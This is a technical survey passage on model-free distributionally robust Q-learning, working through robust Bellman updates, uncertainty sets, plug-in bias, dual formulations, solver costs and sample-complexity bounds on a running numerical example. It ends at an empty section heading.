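# Model-free robust Q-learning and the inner minimisation in robust Bellman updates

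## The robust Bellman update and why one sampled transition does not estimate it

Robust Q-learning is a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that search for decision rules that still work when the environment behaves somewhat differently from the one that produced the training data. Reinforcement learning means learning how to act from experience of rewards. In Q-learning, a classic method, the learner keeps a table that scores every action in every situation and corrects one entry after each step. The usual justification for Q-learning assumes that training and deployment share the same dynamics, but often they don't. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a promotions engine that a company trains on customers in one region and uses in another.

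The theory behind the robust version comes from operations research. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems. They therefore planned against the worst probabilities in a set around the estimate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed much the same theory at about the same time. Both approaches require the planner to specify the set. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, studied the case where the learner observes only sampled transitions, not the probabilities.

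### Markov decision processes and ordinary Q-learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions. At each step the learner is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P^0(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. A policy assigns an action to each state.

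The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^0(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Someone who knows $P^0$ can solve this by starting from any table of Q-values and applying the right-hand side over and over. Q-learning does without $P^0$. After each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it changes a single entry:

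$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and the bracket is the target. The target uses the value of one sampled next state, whereas the Bellman equation averages over all of them. This is harmless because the expected value of $V(s')$ is exactly the sum in the Bellman equation. The target is therefore unbiased, meaning that the errors in individual targets cancel on average. Wang and colleagues describe the method as stochastic approximation, in which each update is the exact Bellman update plus noise with mean zero. Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate average the noise away.

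In the example used from here on, a state-action pair leads to three possible next states, whose current values are 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is $0.2\times 0 + 0.3\times 5 + 0.5\times 10 = 6.5$. A single draw returns 0, 5 or 10, but Q-learning only needs the draws to average 6.5, which they do.

### The robust Bellman update

Suppose now that $P^0$ is only roughly right for the environment where the policy will run. It becomes the nominal model: the source of the training data and the centre of an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$, which contains every next-state distribution the policy should be able to withstand. The radius of the set says how far those distributions may lie from the nominal one. An imaginary opponent, by convention "nature", picks the member of the set that hurts the learner most. The robust Bellman update is then

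$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,V(s').$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui call the minimisation on the right the "inner problem" in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. We call it the inner minimisation, and we call its result the worst-case value. The robust Q-function is the table that the update leaves unchanged.

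That table gives the best return a policy can guarantee against nature only if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that nature's choice at one state-action pair places no restriction on its choice at another. Iyengar describes this as a form of independence assumption, and it lets the worst case over a whole future split into one small minimisation per step. The assumption is also somewhat pessimistic, because if the real uncertainty is about a single quantity, such as the friction of a floor, a rectangular set still lets nature use high friction in one state and low friction in the next. Nature can also pick a different distribution each time the learner returns to the same pair, although the real environment is probably fixed but unknown. This matters less, because Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that in the discounted infinite-horizon problem the optimal worst-case value is the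 same whether nature commits once or chooses afresh at every step.

The robust update is a contraction, like the ordinary one, so repeating it converges. For any two tables $Q$ and $Q'$, the largest gap between $\mathcal{T}Q$ and $\mathcal{T}Q'$ is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $Q$ and $Q'$. Here is an outline of Iyengar's short proof.

- Take two value functions $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state, and let $q$ be nature's worst choice against $W$.
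- Nature could also use $q$ against $V$, so the worst-case value of $V$ is at most the mean of $V$ under $q$. That mean is at most $d$ above the mean of $W$ under $q$, which is the worst-case value of $W$.
- The same argument with $V$ and $W$ exchanged gives the other direction. The two worst-case values therefore differ by at most $d$, and discounting shrinks the difference to $\gamma d$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, forty-four sweeps over the table cut the error a hundredfold. The argument requires only that nature has the same options against both value functions, whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. The exact update is therefore a contraction for every set below, so its convergence is not a difficulty in what follows.

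### Four uncertainty sets, on the same example

Here $p$ is the nominal next-state distribution at one state-action pair, and $q$ is the distribution nature chooses. Most work on model-free robust Q-learning uses four kinds of uncertainty set.

- The total variation (TV) set of radius $\sigma$ contains every $q$ with $\frac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-p(s')| \le \sigma$. Nature may move at most $\sigma$ of probability from some next states to others.
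- The chi-square set of radius $\delta$ contains every $q$ with $\sum_{s'} (q(s')-p(s'))^2/p(s') \le \delta$. Changes to rare outcomes use up more of the radius than equal changes to common ones.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) set of radius $\delta$ contains every $q$ with $\sum_{s'} q(s')\log\bigl(q(s')/p(s')\bigr) \le \delta$.
- The R-contamination set contains every mixture $(1-R)\,p + R\,u$, where $u$ is any distribution at all. With probability $R$, nature picks the next state freely.

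For the TV set with radius 0.2, the worst case moves 0.2 of probability from the best outcome to the worst, which turns (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The mean falls to $0.3\times5 + 0.3\times10 = 4.5$.

For the chi-square set, Iyengar showed that the worst-case value is the mean minus $\sqrt{\delta\times\text{variance}}$, as long as none of the corresponding probabilities is negative. The mean square of the next-state values is $0.3\times25 + 0.5\times100 = 57.5$, so the variance is $57.5 - 6.5^2 = 15.25$. With radius 0.16, the worst-case value is $6.5 - \sqrt{0.16\times15.25} = 6.5 - 1.56 = 4.94$. The worst-case probabilities are about (0.333, 0.346, 0.321), all positive, so the formula applies.

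In the KL set, nature multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\beta}$ and rescales, choosing $\beta$ so that the divergence equals the radius. For a radius of 0.16, $\beta \approx 7.2$. Under R-contamination, nature puts its free probability on the lowest value, so the worst-case expected value is $0.8\times6.5 + 0.2\times0 = 5.2$.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Nature's probabilities for 0, 5, 10 | Worst-case value |
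|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 6.5 |
| R-contamination | 0.2 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.32 | 4.94 |
| TV | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 4.5 |
| KL | 0.16 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 4.22 |

The two rows with radius 0.16 show that equal radii do not mean equal caution. Conventions also differ between papers. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) and *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) both put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square sum, so a radius of 0.08 in their notation is 0.16 here. TV and R-contamination are directly comparable. Wang and Zou (2021) note in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* that the R-contamination set lies inside the TV set of the same radius. They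 conclude that the TV set is less conservative. This seems to be backwards, because the larger set contains more transition distributions and so has a lower worst-case value, 4.5 for TV against 5.2 for R-contamination.

The sets also differ in which next states they allow. Chi-square and KL sets contain only distributions that reweight next states with positive nominal probability. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) chose chi-square for this reason in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning...*. They have in mind cases where known disturbances or actuator failures become more or less frequent but no new mechanism appears. TV and R-contamination sets also include distributions that put probability on next states the nominal model rules out.

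### Where the samples come from

A learner can get its transitions in three ways, and much of the difference between algorithms comes down to which of them they assume.

A generative model is a simulator that returns a fresh next state for any state-action pair on request, any number of times. With a single trajectory, the data come from one continuing run of a fixed behaviour policy. Mandal and colleagues specify that the learner cannot reset the process or request more next states from a pair of its choice. It has to wait until the run returns to that pair. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the delay by $\mu_{\min}$, the long-run share of time that the process spends at its least-visited pair. If $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.001, the process visits that pair once in a thousand steps on average. The third possibility is a fixed dataset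 collected earlier, which the learner cannot add to and which may lack some pairs altogether.

All three supply next states from the nominal model, not from nature's distribution. Wang and Zou call this the "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, where a learner evaluates one policy using data from another.

### What goes wrong with a single transition

Roy and colleagues write that the approach of the early papers "breaks down" at this point. The uncertainty set is centred on the unknown $p$, and the learner has only a next state sampled from $p$. A plug-in estimate would treat the observed frequencies as the nominal model, build the uncertainty set around them, and minimise over that set. This seems a natural repair because ordinary Q-learning is itself a plug-in method with a sample of one.

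With the chi-square set the attempt fails completely. After one draw, the observed frequencies put probability 1 on a single next state. The set allows reweighting only among outcomes with positive observed probability, so it contains only the observed distribution. The worst-case value is therefore the sampled value itself, whether 10, 5 or 0. Averaged over draws, this gives 6.5, the ordinary mean, at any radius, so the update reduces to ordinary Q-learning. Liang and colleagues made this calculation for the Cressie–Read divergences, a family that includes chi-square and KL.

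The algebra shows where the robustness goes. One can rewrite the chi-square minimisation as a maximisation over a single real number $\eta$, which is an instance of what is known as a scalar dual:

$$\min_{q}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s') = \max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - \sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[(\eta - V(s'))_+^2\bigr]}\Bigr\}.$$

The subscript plus means negative numbers count as zero. In the running example, the best $\eta$ is about 16.26 and the maximum is 4.94, as before. With a single draw, the expectation has one term and the square root cancels the square, leaving $\eta - 1.077\,(\eta - V(s'))_+$. This expression rises with slope 1 until $\eta$ reaches $V(s')$ and then declines slowly, so its maximum is $V(s')$.

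This error has two sources. The first is the square root, because, as Mandal and colleagues point out, one transition gives an unbiased estimate of the mean square inside the root but not of the root itself. Even if the learner knew the correct $\eta$ of 16.26, the one-draw objective would average 5.75, which is 0.81 too high. The second source is choosing $\eta$ anew for each draw so that it fits that draw perfectly. This adds the remaining 0.75, so knowing the correct $\eta$ would remove only about half of the error.

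### Why plug-in estimates are too high

More draws reduce the error, but any bias is still upward because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution. To show convexity, take two nominal distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the worst-case distributions within the radius of each. For TV, chi-square and KL, the equal mixture of $q_1$ and $q_2$ lies within the same radius of the equal mixture of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The expected value under the mixture of $q_1$ and $q_2$ is the average of the two worst-case values, so the worst-case value for the mixed nominal distribution is at most that average.

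The observed frequencies are random, and their average is the true $p$. Because the worst-case value is convex in $p$, Jensen's inequality implies that the plug-in estimate is on average at least as high as the true worst-case value. The calculation with one draw is the extreme case. The three point masses have worst-case values 0, 5 and 10, which average 6.5 when weighted by $p$, while $p$ itself has a worst-case value of 4.94. R-contamination has no such bias because its worst-case value is linear in $p$, which makes Jensen's inequality an equality. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) states that the empirical mean is unbiased, whereas the minimum over an empirical uncertainty set is biased because it is nonlinear in the nominal model.

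The size of the error depends on the uncertainty set. For TV, a single draw still captures part of the worst-case reduction. Around a point mass at the observed state, the TV set of radius 0.2 lets nature move 0.2 of probability to the lowest value, so a draw of 10 gives 8 and a draw of 5 gives 4. The average over draws is 5.2, which is above the true 4.5. It is exactly the worst-case value for R-contamination, because the two sets coincide around a point mass. A learner that uses the one-draw TV estimate therefore solves a well-defined robust problem, but a milder one than intended.

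For chi-square, two draws lower the average plug-in estimate from 6.5 to 5.68, and at ten draws the excess over 4.94 is only about 0.1. General guarantees are much weaker. Levy and colleagues proved that small batches understate the worst-case loss on average, so with rewards they overstate the worst-case value. They also showed that for chi-square the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ with $n$ draws. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) gives an explicit bound without the logarithm, which in the notation used here is $2M\sqrt{1+\delta}/\sqrt{n}$ for values of size at most $M$. For ten draws in the running example, this bound is 6.8, which is more than the nominal mean and therefore too loose to be useful for batches that small.

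Ten draws may not be enough for Q-learning, even though Levy and colleagues found the bias negligible at batch sizes as small as 10 when they trained image classifiers. Q-learning's estimates feed into each other, so an overestimate in one update becomes part of the next-state value in later updates. If the plug-in estimate is too high by at most $b$ at every state-action pair, the contraction property bounds the error in the final Q-values by $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. An excess of 0.1 can therefore grow to 0.9 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and to 9.9 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Smaller step sizes average out noise but do not reduce this systematic error. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) accepts a biased update, and its analysis centres on controlling how the bias accumulates.

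The other feature is rare outcomes. Ten draws miss the next state with value 0 about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and nature cannot assign that state any probability in a chi-square or KL set built on such a sample. If its probability were 0.01, ten draws would miss it about 90% of the time. The same paper gives this as the intuition for why its sample bound depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability, because in the worst case the learner has to know every outcome that can occur.

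### Two costs

Avoiding the inner minimisation can mean reducing computation or reducing the amount of data needed. Given $p$, an algorithm has to find the minimum for every state-action pair in every sweep. This took a few lines in the running example, and there are fast algorithms based on sorting or bisection for larger problems. Reducing the data means needing fewer transitions to estimate that minimum well.

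A planner who knows the nominal model faces only the first. A learner with samples faces the second whether or not it also faces the first, and a better solver will not reduce it, since the exact chi-square minimum around one draw is still 6.5 on average. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a stored transition model also takes on the order of $S^2A$ numbers, while a Q-table takes $SA$, and Jiao and Li and others want to save that memory. A method can therefore avoid both the minimisation and the stored model and still need far more data than ordinary Q-learning. R-contamination is the exception among the four sets, since one draw and the lowest value in the table give an unbiased target. For the other three, the learner has to get the missing information about $p$ from repeated draws from the same pair or from running estimates that it keeps between visits.

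## Solving the inner minimisation when the transition model is known or estimated

The alternative to model-free learning is to estimate the transition probabilities first and then plan. A learner with a generative model samples $N$ next states for every state-action pair and uses their observed frequencies as the nominal model. It builds the uncertainty set around this model and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman update to a table of Q-values. The final policy picks the action with the largest Q-value in each state. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, call the planning stage distributionally robust value iteration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts at zero, the table's distance from the exact solution of the estimated problem is at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ after $t$ sweeps. With $\gamma = 0.9$,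 this bound falls below 0.001 after 88 sweeps.

This is also a plug-in method, but it pools all $N$ draws from a state-action pair into a single estimate, so the upward bias shrinks as $N$ grows. However, the model-based learner has to store the estimated model and solve $SA$ inner minimisations in every sweep. The case for a model-free method therefore depends on how much computation those minimisations take and how many draws the estimate needs.

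### The TV minimisation by hand

For a TV set, the inner minimisation is mostly a matter of sorting.

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Take probability from the state with the highest value and give it to the state with the lowest, until the amount moved equals the radius.
3. If the top state runs out first, continue with the next-highest.

In the running example (values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the procedure never reaches step 3 when the radius is 0.2. When the radius is 0.6, nature moves 0.5 from the top state and 0.1 from the middle state to the bottom state. The probabilities become (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the worst-case value is 1.

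As the radius grows from zero, the worst-case value falls from the nominal mean of 6.5 at a rate of 10 per unit of radius, because nature is moving probability from a value of 10 to a value of 0. At radius 0.5, the state with value 10 has no probability left and the worst-case value is 1.5. It then falls by 5 per unit and reaches 0 at radius 0.8. The curve is made up of straight pieces, each flatter than the one before.

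### Scalar duals

The same minimum comes out of a search over one real number. For the TV set, Shi and colleagues use the scalar dual

$$\min_{q}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s') = \max_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\} - \sigma\bigl(\alpha - \min_{s'}V(s')\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest to the highest value of any state. The best $\alpha$ is the value of the state that nature is emptying when the radius runs out. For radius 0.2 that is 10, and the formula gives $6.5 - 0.2\times10 = 4.5$. For radius 0.6 it is 5. Cutting every value off at 5 lowers the mean to 4, and $4 - 0.6\times5 = 1$, as in the hand calculation.

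Their dual for the chi-square set also cuts off high values:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\min\{V,\alpha\}\bigr] - \sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_p\bigl(\min\{V,\alpha\}\bigr)}\Bigr\}.$$

At a small radius the best $\alpha$ is the highest value, so the cut-off has no effect and the expression is Iyengar's formula from the previous section. At a larger radius the cut-off changes the result. With $\delta = 2$ in the running example, the formula without a cut-off gives 0.98 because it assigns a negative probability to the top state. The best cut-off, about 6.46, gives the true worst-case value of 1.27.

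For the KL set, the dual comes from replacing the constraint with a penalty. If nature pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence, the lowest total of expected value and penalty is $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-V/\beta}]$. Subtracting $\beta\delta$ for the divergence that the set allows for free, and choosing the best price, gives

$$\max_{\beta>0}\Bigl\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-V/\beta}\bigr] - \beta\delta\Bigr\}.$$

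With $\delta = 0.16$ and $\beta = 7.2$ this is $5.37 - 1.15 = 4.22$, the KL entry in the earlier table.

Evaluating the dual objective at each trial value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ takes one pass over the next states. The TV and KL objectives are concave and the chi-square objective has a single peak, so bisection on the sign of the slope finds the maximum quickly. Most model-free methods start from the duals because the nominal distribution appears in them only through expectations of functions of $V$.

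### What one inner minimisation costs

A planner who ignores this structure can solve the TV problem with a general linear-programming solver. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives the worst-case running time of that approach as order $S^{4.5}$ for one state-action pair, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by about 23. The paper's own algorithm takes order $S\log S$ time, the same as sorting. The paper uses the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute changes in probability, which is twice the TV distance.

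The algorithm is a homotopy method: it starts at radius zero, where the worst case is the nominal distribution itself, and follows the solution as the radius grows. At any moment, exactly one state gives up probability and exactly one receives it. In an ordinary $L_1$ set, the receiver is always the state with the lowest value, and the method reduces to the hand calculation above. Iyengar already had an algorithm of similar speed for that case. The harder case is a weighted $L_1$ set, in which changing the probability of some next states uses up more of the radius than changing that of others.

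One of their examples has four next states with values 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. Moving probability from state 1 to state 4 lowers the expected value by 2.9 per unit moved and uses 3 units of radius, a reduction of 0.97 per unit of radius. Moving it to state 2 instead lowers the expected value by 2 but uses only 2 units of radius, a reduction of 1 per unit. Nature therefore moves it to state 2 first. Once state 1 is empty, the best remaining move is to shift that same probability from state 2 to state 4, which lowers the expected value by 0.9 per unit of radius.

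A simple implementation sorts every possible pair of giver and receiver, which takes time of order $S^2\log S$, and Ho and colleagues found it no faster in practice than good commercial solvers. Discarding unnecessary receivers speeds it up. A state never needs to receive probability if another state has a lower value and no greater weight, so at most one candidate receiver remains for each distinct weight. With $C$ distinct weights, the running time is of order $CS\log(CS)$, which is no improvement if every weight is different.

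### Partial policy iteration

Solving each minimisation faster does not reduce the number of sweeps. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 919 at $\gamma = 0.995$, and each sweep requires a minimisation for every action in every state.

Ho and colleagues' partial policy iteration spends most of its computation on one action per state. It alternates between an improvement step, which applies the full robust update once and records the best action in each state, and an evaluation step, which holds that policy fixed and estimates its worst-case return. Since only nature chooses during evaluation, this step is an ordinary MDP in which nature's actions are the distributions in the uncertainty set, and any standard MDP algorithm can solve it.

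"Partial" means that the algorithm solves this second problem only approximately. Early policies are poor, so evaluating them precisely wastes computation. The algorithm therefore starts with a loose tolerance $\epsilon_1$ and tightens it so that $\epsilon_{k+1}\le\gamma^c\epsilon_k$ for some $c>1$. The gap to the optimal policy then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, up to a constant, which matches the guarantee for robust value iteration. The algorithm stops when the full update changes no value by more than $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$, which ensures that the policy is within $\Delta$ of optimal. The improvement step has to use the robust update, because variants that improve the policy against a fixed transition model can fail to converge to the optimum.

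Ho and colleagues timed their methods on two problems with $\gamma = 0.995$. In the inventory problem, a retailer decides how much stock to order, so there are many actions and many possible next states. The cart-pole problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, has two actions and few next states per action. They first timed 200 sweeps of the robust update with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and with the homotopy method. They then timed how long value iteration and partial policy iteration (PPI) took to solve the problems completely, with both using the homotopy method.

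| Problem | States | Weights | 200 sweeps, Gurobi (s) | 200 sweeps, homotopy (s) | Full solution, value iteration (s) | Full solution, PPI (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | equal | 13.96 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Inventory | 500 | equal | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | equal | over 10,000 | 20.00 | 8.65 | 0.59 |
| Inventory | 100 | varied | 13.85 | 0.75 | 10.28 | 0.14 |
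| Inventory | 500 | varied | 440.35 | 20.69 | 140.53 | 2.11 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | varied | 4,071.47 | 109.27 | 393.90 | 6.90 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | equal | 9.50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | varied | 12.70 | 1.93 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

On the inventory problem, the homotopy method is at least 500 times faster than Gurobi with equal weights and 18 to 37 times faster with varied ones. The 20 seconds for 1,000 states looks like an outlier, since the time rises 55-fold from 500 states and a complete solution of the same problem took less than half as long. Partial policy iteration gives a further speedup of 10 to 73 times on the inventory problem, where trying every action is slow, but little or no speedup on the cart-pole problem with equal weights. An older method, robust modified policy iteration, was even faster on the two larger inventory problems with equal weights (0.06 and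 0.23 seconds). These experiments also allowed no probability on next states with zero nominal probability, which makes the uncertainty sets somewhat smaller than the TV set defined earlier.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports a prototype that handles a million states in under a minute, mainly for objectives without discounting. So when the transition probabilities are available, the inner minimisation rarely makes a TV problem intractable.

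### When nature cannot see the action

All of this assumes an (s,a)-rectangular set, where nature chooses after seeing the learner's action. Ho and colleagues think this often gives nature too much power and makes policies overly conservative. A state-rectangular set limits nature to a single budget for each state, which it must divide among the actions, knowing the policy but not which action the learner will draw.

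Suppose a state has two actions, both of which lead with certainty to a next state worth 10, and nature may shift a total probability of 0.2, split between the actions as it chooses, to a state worth 0. If the learner always takes the first action, nature shifts the full 0.2 on that action and the worst-case value is 8. If the learner chooses between the actions with a fair coin, a shift on either action matters only half the time, so the worst-case value is 9. The best policy is therefore randomised, since either deterministic policy has a worst-case value of only 8.

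This is awkward for Q-learning, which scores each action separately and takes the maximum. In a state-rectangular problem, how much the worst-case model lowers one action's value depends on how often the policy takes the others, so an action has no worst-case value of its own. If the Q-table applied the full budget to each action, both entries would be 8. The greedy policy would then guarantee only 8, although another policy could guarantee 9, and more data would not close the gap.

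With a known model, the problem is still manageable. Ho and colleagues use bisection to find the lowest value to which nature can push every action at once. In the example, pushing both actions down to 9 requires a budget of 0.1 for each, which uses up the total exactly. The homotopy method computes the budget required for each action, so the total work is close to linear in $SA$ for equal weights, compared with order $S^{4.5}A^{4.5}$ for a general solver.

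That approach relies on the $L_1$ problem being piecewise linear. For state-rectangular KL sets and sets based on squared Euclidean distance, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020), in *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs*, avoid solving the minimisation in full. They treat each state as a game between the policy and nature, take small gradient-like steps for both players, and occasionally update the value function. They then return an average of the policies along the way. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, their method takes order $A^2S^3\log S\,\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ operations, while value iteration with a standard interior-point solver takes $A^{3.5}S^{4.5}\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ on the Euclidean sets. The first-order method scales much better with the size of the problem but much worse with precision, since ten times the accuracy takes more than ten times the work.

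### Exact solutions in strongly polynomial time

Value iteration approaches the robust Q-function but generally doesn't reach it exactly. Several papers from 2026 study whether a strongly polynomial algorithm can find the exact optimum, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Such algorithms have been known for years for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. The robust case is harder because the inner minimisation is over infinitely many distributions. If the set of distributions has flat sides, it is enough to consider its corners, but there can be exponentially many of them.

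Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for $L_\infty$ sets, which limit how much any single probability may change. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to $L_1$ sets, and therefore to TV. For a fixed discount factor, they bounded the number of policy changes by order $SA$ and the number of rounds in each evaluation by order $S^3\log^2 S$. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improved the overall operation counts and added weighted $L_1$, interval and Wasserstein sets, the last of which limit how far probability may travel between states. They also wrote the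 whole robust problem as one linear program, with the improvement steps of policy iteration built into its constraints.

The limits of these results are fairly sharp.

- All the bounds hold the discount factor fixed. Zhong and Ye show that an equally compact linear program with the discount factor as part of the input would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a long-standing open problem.
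- A strongly polynomial algorithm for every set with flat sides would also give one for linear programming in general, which is another open problem.
- For $L_p$ sets with whole-number $p$ above 1, including Euclidean balls, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues show that even evaluating a fixed policy exactly is at least as hard as comparing a sum of $p$-th roots with a whole number. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for that when $p = 2$.
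- State-rectangular problems can have irrational optimal values even when all the data are rational, which rules out a linear program of this kind.

Chi-square sets can also produce irrational values, such as the worst-case value of $6.5 - \sqrt{2.44}$ in the running example. This hardly matters for a learner, because an estimated model already contains sampling error, and a solution accurate to well within that error is as good as an exact one.

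### How many samples the estimate needs

Shi and colleagues settled this question for TV sets, up to logarithmic factors. With a generative model and rewards between 0 and 1, the model-based method returns a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every state, once the total number of draws reaches the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

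The result holds for small enough $\varepsilon$ and for any planner that solves the estimated problem accurately enough. The new bound grows with $SA$, whereas earlier bounds grew with $S^2A$, the number of entries in the transition model. The learner can therefore find a good policy long before it has an accurate estimate of every transition probability.

They also proved a matching lower bound. They constructed pairs of robust problems so similar that, with fewer draws than a constant multiple of this expression, any method misses the target on at least one problem in the pair with probability at least 1/8. The bound covers every algorithm that learns from such draws, so a model-free method can at best match the model-based one here, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, model-free methods can match model-based ones. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust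 Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) lists both model-based and Q-learning-type algorithms that reach the optimal order, $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$.

The two bounds agree when the radius is below $1-\gamma$, but for a larger radius the robust problem needs fewer samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the ordinary bound is $10^6$ draws per state-action pair and the robust bound is 50,000.

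The reason is that a strong opponent makes states more alike. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values of any state. Wherever the learner is, nature can ensure that the next state is the worst one with probability at least $\sigma$. The best state is therefore worth at most $1 + \gamma\bigl((1-\sigma)M + \sigma m\bigr)$. Subtracting $m$ and rearranging, with rewards that are never negative, gives

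$$M - m \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the range of values is at most 100 without robustness and at most 4.8 with $\sigma = 0.2$. Next-state values that are close together have a small variance, so fewer draws are needed to estimate their average.

Part of the advantage comes from measuring error in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but about a fifth of a range of 4.8. If the error must instead be a given fraction of the largest possible range, the same two bounds require about twenty times more samples in the robust problem, rather than twenty times fewer.

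Chi-square sets do not have this advantage even in absolute terms. The upper bound of Shi and colleagues is of order $SA(1+\delta)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. At a radius around 1 their lower bound matches it, so the robust problem needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the ordinary one, or 100 times as many at $\gamma = 0.99$. For radii above the order of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, the lower bound grows in proportion to the radius. Away from radii around 1, the two bounds differ by a factor that can reach the order of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so the exact number of samples needed there is unknown.

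The difference comes from how each set changes the probability $p$ of a bad outcome. With a TV set, the worst-case probability is $p+\sigma$, so an error of 0.005 in the estimate of $p$ stays 0.005. With a chi-square set, the worst-case probability is $p + \sqrt{\delta p(1-p)}$, and the square root is steep near zero. With $\delta = 1$, a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.109, while an estimate of 0.005 becomes 0.076. The error grows almost sevenfold, and it grows most for rare outcomes, which the learner has seen least often.

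KL sets are also sensitive to rare outcomes, though a very large radius simplifies the problem. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, nature can put all the probability on any next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible. The 2026 paper on KL sets gives the optimal number of draws as order $SA/p_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors.

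## Choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case has a closed form

Ordinary Q-learning can use single transitions because its target depends on the nominal distribution $p$ only through an average. A robust learner can do the same if the worst-case value is an average under $p$ plus a term it can compute without knowing $p$. The TV, chi-square and KL sets don't have this property, so several methods use other sets. Most of these methods add only one term to the Q-learning update. In some of them, however, the extra term has no effect on the final policy.

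### Dropping the limits on probabilities

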